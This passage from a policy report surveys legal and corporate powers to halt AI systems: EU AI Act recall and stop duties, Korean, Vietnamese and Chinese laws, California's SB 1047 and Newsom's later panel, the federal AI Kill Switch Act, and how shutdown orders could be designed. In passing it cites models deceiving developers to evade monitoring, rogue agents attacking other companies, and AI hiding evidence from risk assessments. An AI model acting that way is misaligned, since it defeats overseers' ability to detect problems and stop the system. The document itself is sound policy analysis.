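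The authority's powers extend beyond new sales, because a recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. But no public authority can press the stop button itself. The Act mainly coordinates the parties by requiring them to notify one another, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. Fifteen working days is three weeks, which may be acceptable for a faulty household appliance but is far too long for a system that is misranking emergency patients. Until the authority acts, other hospitals must rely on the provider or notice the fault themselves.

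A hospital may find the fault hard to identify because it must judge the system against the provider's own instructions. The duty to act can also move to a company that is less able to stop the system. A software supplier that sells the ranking system under its own name becomes the provider. The company that trained and still runs the model must then give the supplier information and technical access, but mainly for certifying the system. To fill this gap, their contract can give the supplier a working way to have the model stopped.

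Most of the duties that directly govern a running system do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Power or duty | Who uses it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in stop, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing the system | 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
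| Duty to suspend use, Article 26(5) | The organisation using the system | The same two dates |
| Market powers, Articles 79 to 83 | National authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | 2 August 2026 |

The market powers are in force, but they will probably have limited use against high-risk systems until the duties they enforce apply. For now, the Commission's power over general-purpose models is more useful.

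The delay is partly because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The Act doesn't define a "safe state" either, so providers have little official guidance on building a compliant stop. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and argues that the amendment only gave Brussels more time. The extra year or two will help with the stop button only if the standards bodies use it to specify what the button must do.

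### Korea, Vietnam and China

Outside Europe, the main binding powers differ most in what sets them off.

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The head of any central government agency | Activate an emergency shutdown, unless it has good cause not to |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | A violation found by an investigation | The Minister of Science and ICT | End or correct the violation |
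| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | A serious incident | The company, or a state agency when necessary | Repair, suspend or recall the system |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Illegal content | The provider; regulators if it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious | Stop producing and sending the content; suspend the service if ordered |
| China, measures on human-like AI services of 2026 | A major security threat; separately, a violation of the measures | The provider for a threat, regulators for a violation | Limit or stop the service and keep the records; stop it if ordered |

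Korea's older law comes closest to an emergency power, because an agency can act before anyone is hurt. But the minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A company without one might be unable to carry out a valid request, and could argue that this is good cause for not complying. The newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, doesn't solve this problem. It provides funding for research into how emergency shutdown could work, although the older law's shutdown article dates from 2020.

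Every central agency has the power to make requests, so none has to wait for one overworked office. However, a company may receive requests from an agency it has never dealt with, or conflicting requests from two agencies, and has to check quickly that they are genuine.

Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, the most complete national allocation of responsibility for stopping a system. Article 12 generally requires a serious incident before a system can be stopped. Systems that were already running when the law took effect are a temporary exception. They have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, and during that time the authority can suspend any that it believes could cause serious harm. A new system with the same fault may have to cause an incident before it can be stopped.

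China's provisions serve mainly to control information. They let regulators close a service that keeps producing banned content, but they do not require a way to halt an agent that is acting on other computers. Under the 2026 measures, a provider that limits or stops a service because of a security threat must preserve the relevant records, a useful requirement that most of the other laws lack.

### California's second attempt

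California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use the shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would not have given the state the power to order a shutdown.

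The laws that California and New York passed afterwards require developers to report safety incidents, but do not give the authorities that receive the reports the power to stop a model. Under California's SB 53, a developer generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York's deadline, which takes effect in January 2027, will be 72 hours. If people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to inform an authority within 24 hours.

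On 18 September 2026, after several incidents with rogue agents, Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes it as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff alongside independent audits, but did not require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Five days later Newsom named four advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The proposals before them included placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and requiring an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

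The resulting report came out on 18 November and goes considerably further than SB 1047. It recommends that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

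If the state can order a stop only after a company refuses to shut its system down, the first decision stays with the people who know the system best, but the company could delay by asking for more evidence without saying no. A bill could prevent this by treating silence or an incomplete shutdown as a refusal after a fixed time, perhaps an hour for an agent that is attacking other companies.

None of these recommendations is law yet. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". A proposed ballot initiative would create a commission that could issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*.

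California also considered a stop limited to one conversation. The PAUSE Act, which failed, would have required a companion chatbot to stop replying if a user gave a second credible sign of a crisis within 72 hours, and not resume until a human moderator had reviewed the sign. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, but none of these laws requires the operator to end a conversation.

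### Proposals in Congress

The federal government has influenced releases without a law on stopping AI. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, sets up voluntary government access to new models before release, under a section that expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later in response to an export-control order. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under protest, on the basis of voluntary agreements. In September, six companies signed a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It covers internal controls and audits but not halting a system.

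Perez describes the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, and Hall reported in mid-September that it was still in committee. It would apply to developers above set thresholds for computing power and revenue. The Secretary of Homeland Security would require them to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. After a defined kind of incident, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, from slowing the system to shutting it down.

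Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, after which the company could go to a federal appeals court. On that timetable, Anthropic would have had an answer about the 12 June order by 19 June, though the Secretary could have refused to lift it. Fable 5 was unavailable until 1 July. But the bill probably would not have allowed the June order, because the bill requires an incident to have happened and the government was responding to a way around the model's safeguards. The bill also sets no time limit for a shutdown and no conditions for ending it.

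Feldgoise and colleagues list two other federal proposals that would require kill switches: S. 5417 in the Senate and a bill from Representative Thomas Kean.

| Measure | Status | Trigger | Who decides | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Conditions the developer sets in advance | The developer | Be able to shut down training, the model and its derivatives |
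| California's November report | Recommendations | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | The state | Demonstrate that they can shut down their models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee in September 2026 | A defined incident | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Be able to stop output, end access, suspend a pattern of use and shut down |

### What companies promise

The leading developers' safety policies mostly concern unreleased models. Perez compared the versions in effect in early October 2026 and found no commitment to halt a model that is already running.

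- **Anthropic's** Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, promises to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of three scenarios that depend on what its competitors do.
- **Google DeepMind's** Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, provides for withholding a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.
- **OpenAI's** Preparedness Framework, version 2, promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

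A promise to halt development can also be narrower than it sounds. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the highest level for cyberattacks. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools, but development continued. This may have been a sensible response, but an outsider who had read only "halt" would probably have expected development to stop.

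Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version or turn features off, and how long each change would take to reach every endpoint. It does not require them to build these functions, but they would probably need them to report those times.

The strongest commitment about released models is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Each company that signs it agrees to restrict, withdraw or recall its model if the company itself judges the model's systemic risks unacceptable.

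A company may be able and willing to stop a model even if its policy doesn't say so. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, without an order. But when a policy doesn't cover stopping a model, customers and regulators have no published commitment on when the company would act, how quickly and who would decide, so they can't hold it to one afterwards.

### Company judgement or government judgement

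Michael Vermeer of RAND doubts that companies would use a kill switch even if one were trivial to build. "The incentives are just not aligned," he told Hall, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company €10 million, while leaving the system running would do €50 million of harm on average, mostly to other people. If the company expects to pay for a tenth of that harm, leaving the system running costs it only €5 million. It has a financial reason to stop only if it expects to pay for more than a fifth of the harm. A law that made developers liable for more of the harm could give them that reason without an official order.

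The example leaves out reputation and conscience, which can matter a great deal. But a rule that lets the company decide whether its own system has crossed the threshold for a stop relies on these motives when they may be weakest.

The government doesn't lose revenue when it orders a shutdown, but it usually knows less about the model than the developer does. Developers design the tests and interpret the results, and they may soon leave much of that work to AI. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems might one day produce much of the research behind a risk assessment while being able to hide evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence, which Perez considers a poor safeguard against a system that can obscure the evidence.

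Outside evaluators could narrow the gap if they are independent. Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work. California's panel suggests that state officials might assign the evaluations instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this voluntarily, so a law would still have to specify what happens if an evaluator recommends a stop and the company disagrees.

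Users and employees may notice a problem before any evaluator does. Under the EU's AI Act, the hospital has to report a serious incident to the provider first and then to the authority. Perez proposes that the hospital inform both at once and that the authority be required to give a reasoned decision by a deadline. The nurse who noticed the misranked patients could then trigger an official review without proving what was wrong with the model.

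### Executive orders, court orders and their limits

A court is better protected from political pressure than a minister, but an AI agent can do its damage before a judge has read the application. Officials can act faster, but they can also make mistakes or use the power against a company that has criticised the government. These risks are greatest when the law is vague about what justifies a stop. A phrase like "major security threat" could cover both an agent attacking a power station and a chatbot repeating an embarrassing story about a minister.

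Narrow triggers reduce this danger but miss some serious harm. Korea's emergency power protects lives and bodies, so it probably would not cover an agent emptying thousands of bank accounts. Waiting until an incident has happened provides better evidence but does not prevent the first incident. A law could ease this tradeoff by requiring stronger evidence for broader stops, as a well-designed automatic trigger does.

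When the government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June, the company accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Perez proposes safeguards that would provide some of this. An emergency order would have to name the activity it stops, state its reasons, limit disruption to other users and set conditions for resuming. It would expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary, and the company could get prompt review. If the period were 72 hours, a mistaken order could last three days before officials had to justify it again. This seems better than requiring a court's permission in advance, provided that a judge who reviews the order can see the technical evidence.

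Such orders would also need to reach companies other than the developer. Perez found no law in force that addresses the computing infrastructure that agents run on, and would let the oversight agency give orders to cloud companies, tool gateways and model hosts. The alternative is voluntary cooperation. Security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked together this way to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. One participant said later that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit."

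These safeguards don't include compensation for a wrongful stop. Suppose a week-long shutdown costs a developer €5 million a day and its customers another €20 million a day, or €175 million in total. If the government never has to pay, officials bear little of the cost of a careless order, but if it has to pay whenever the danger turns out to be smaller than it looked, they may hesitate in a real emergency. A reasonable compromise would be to pay only when officials lacked good grounds at the time, whatever investigators discovered later. Railway law applies a similar test to passengers. Pulling the emergency alarm without reasonable cause is an offence, but a passenger who pulls it for good reason and turns out to be wrong does not have to pay for the delay.
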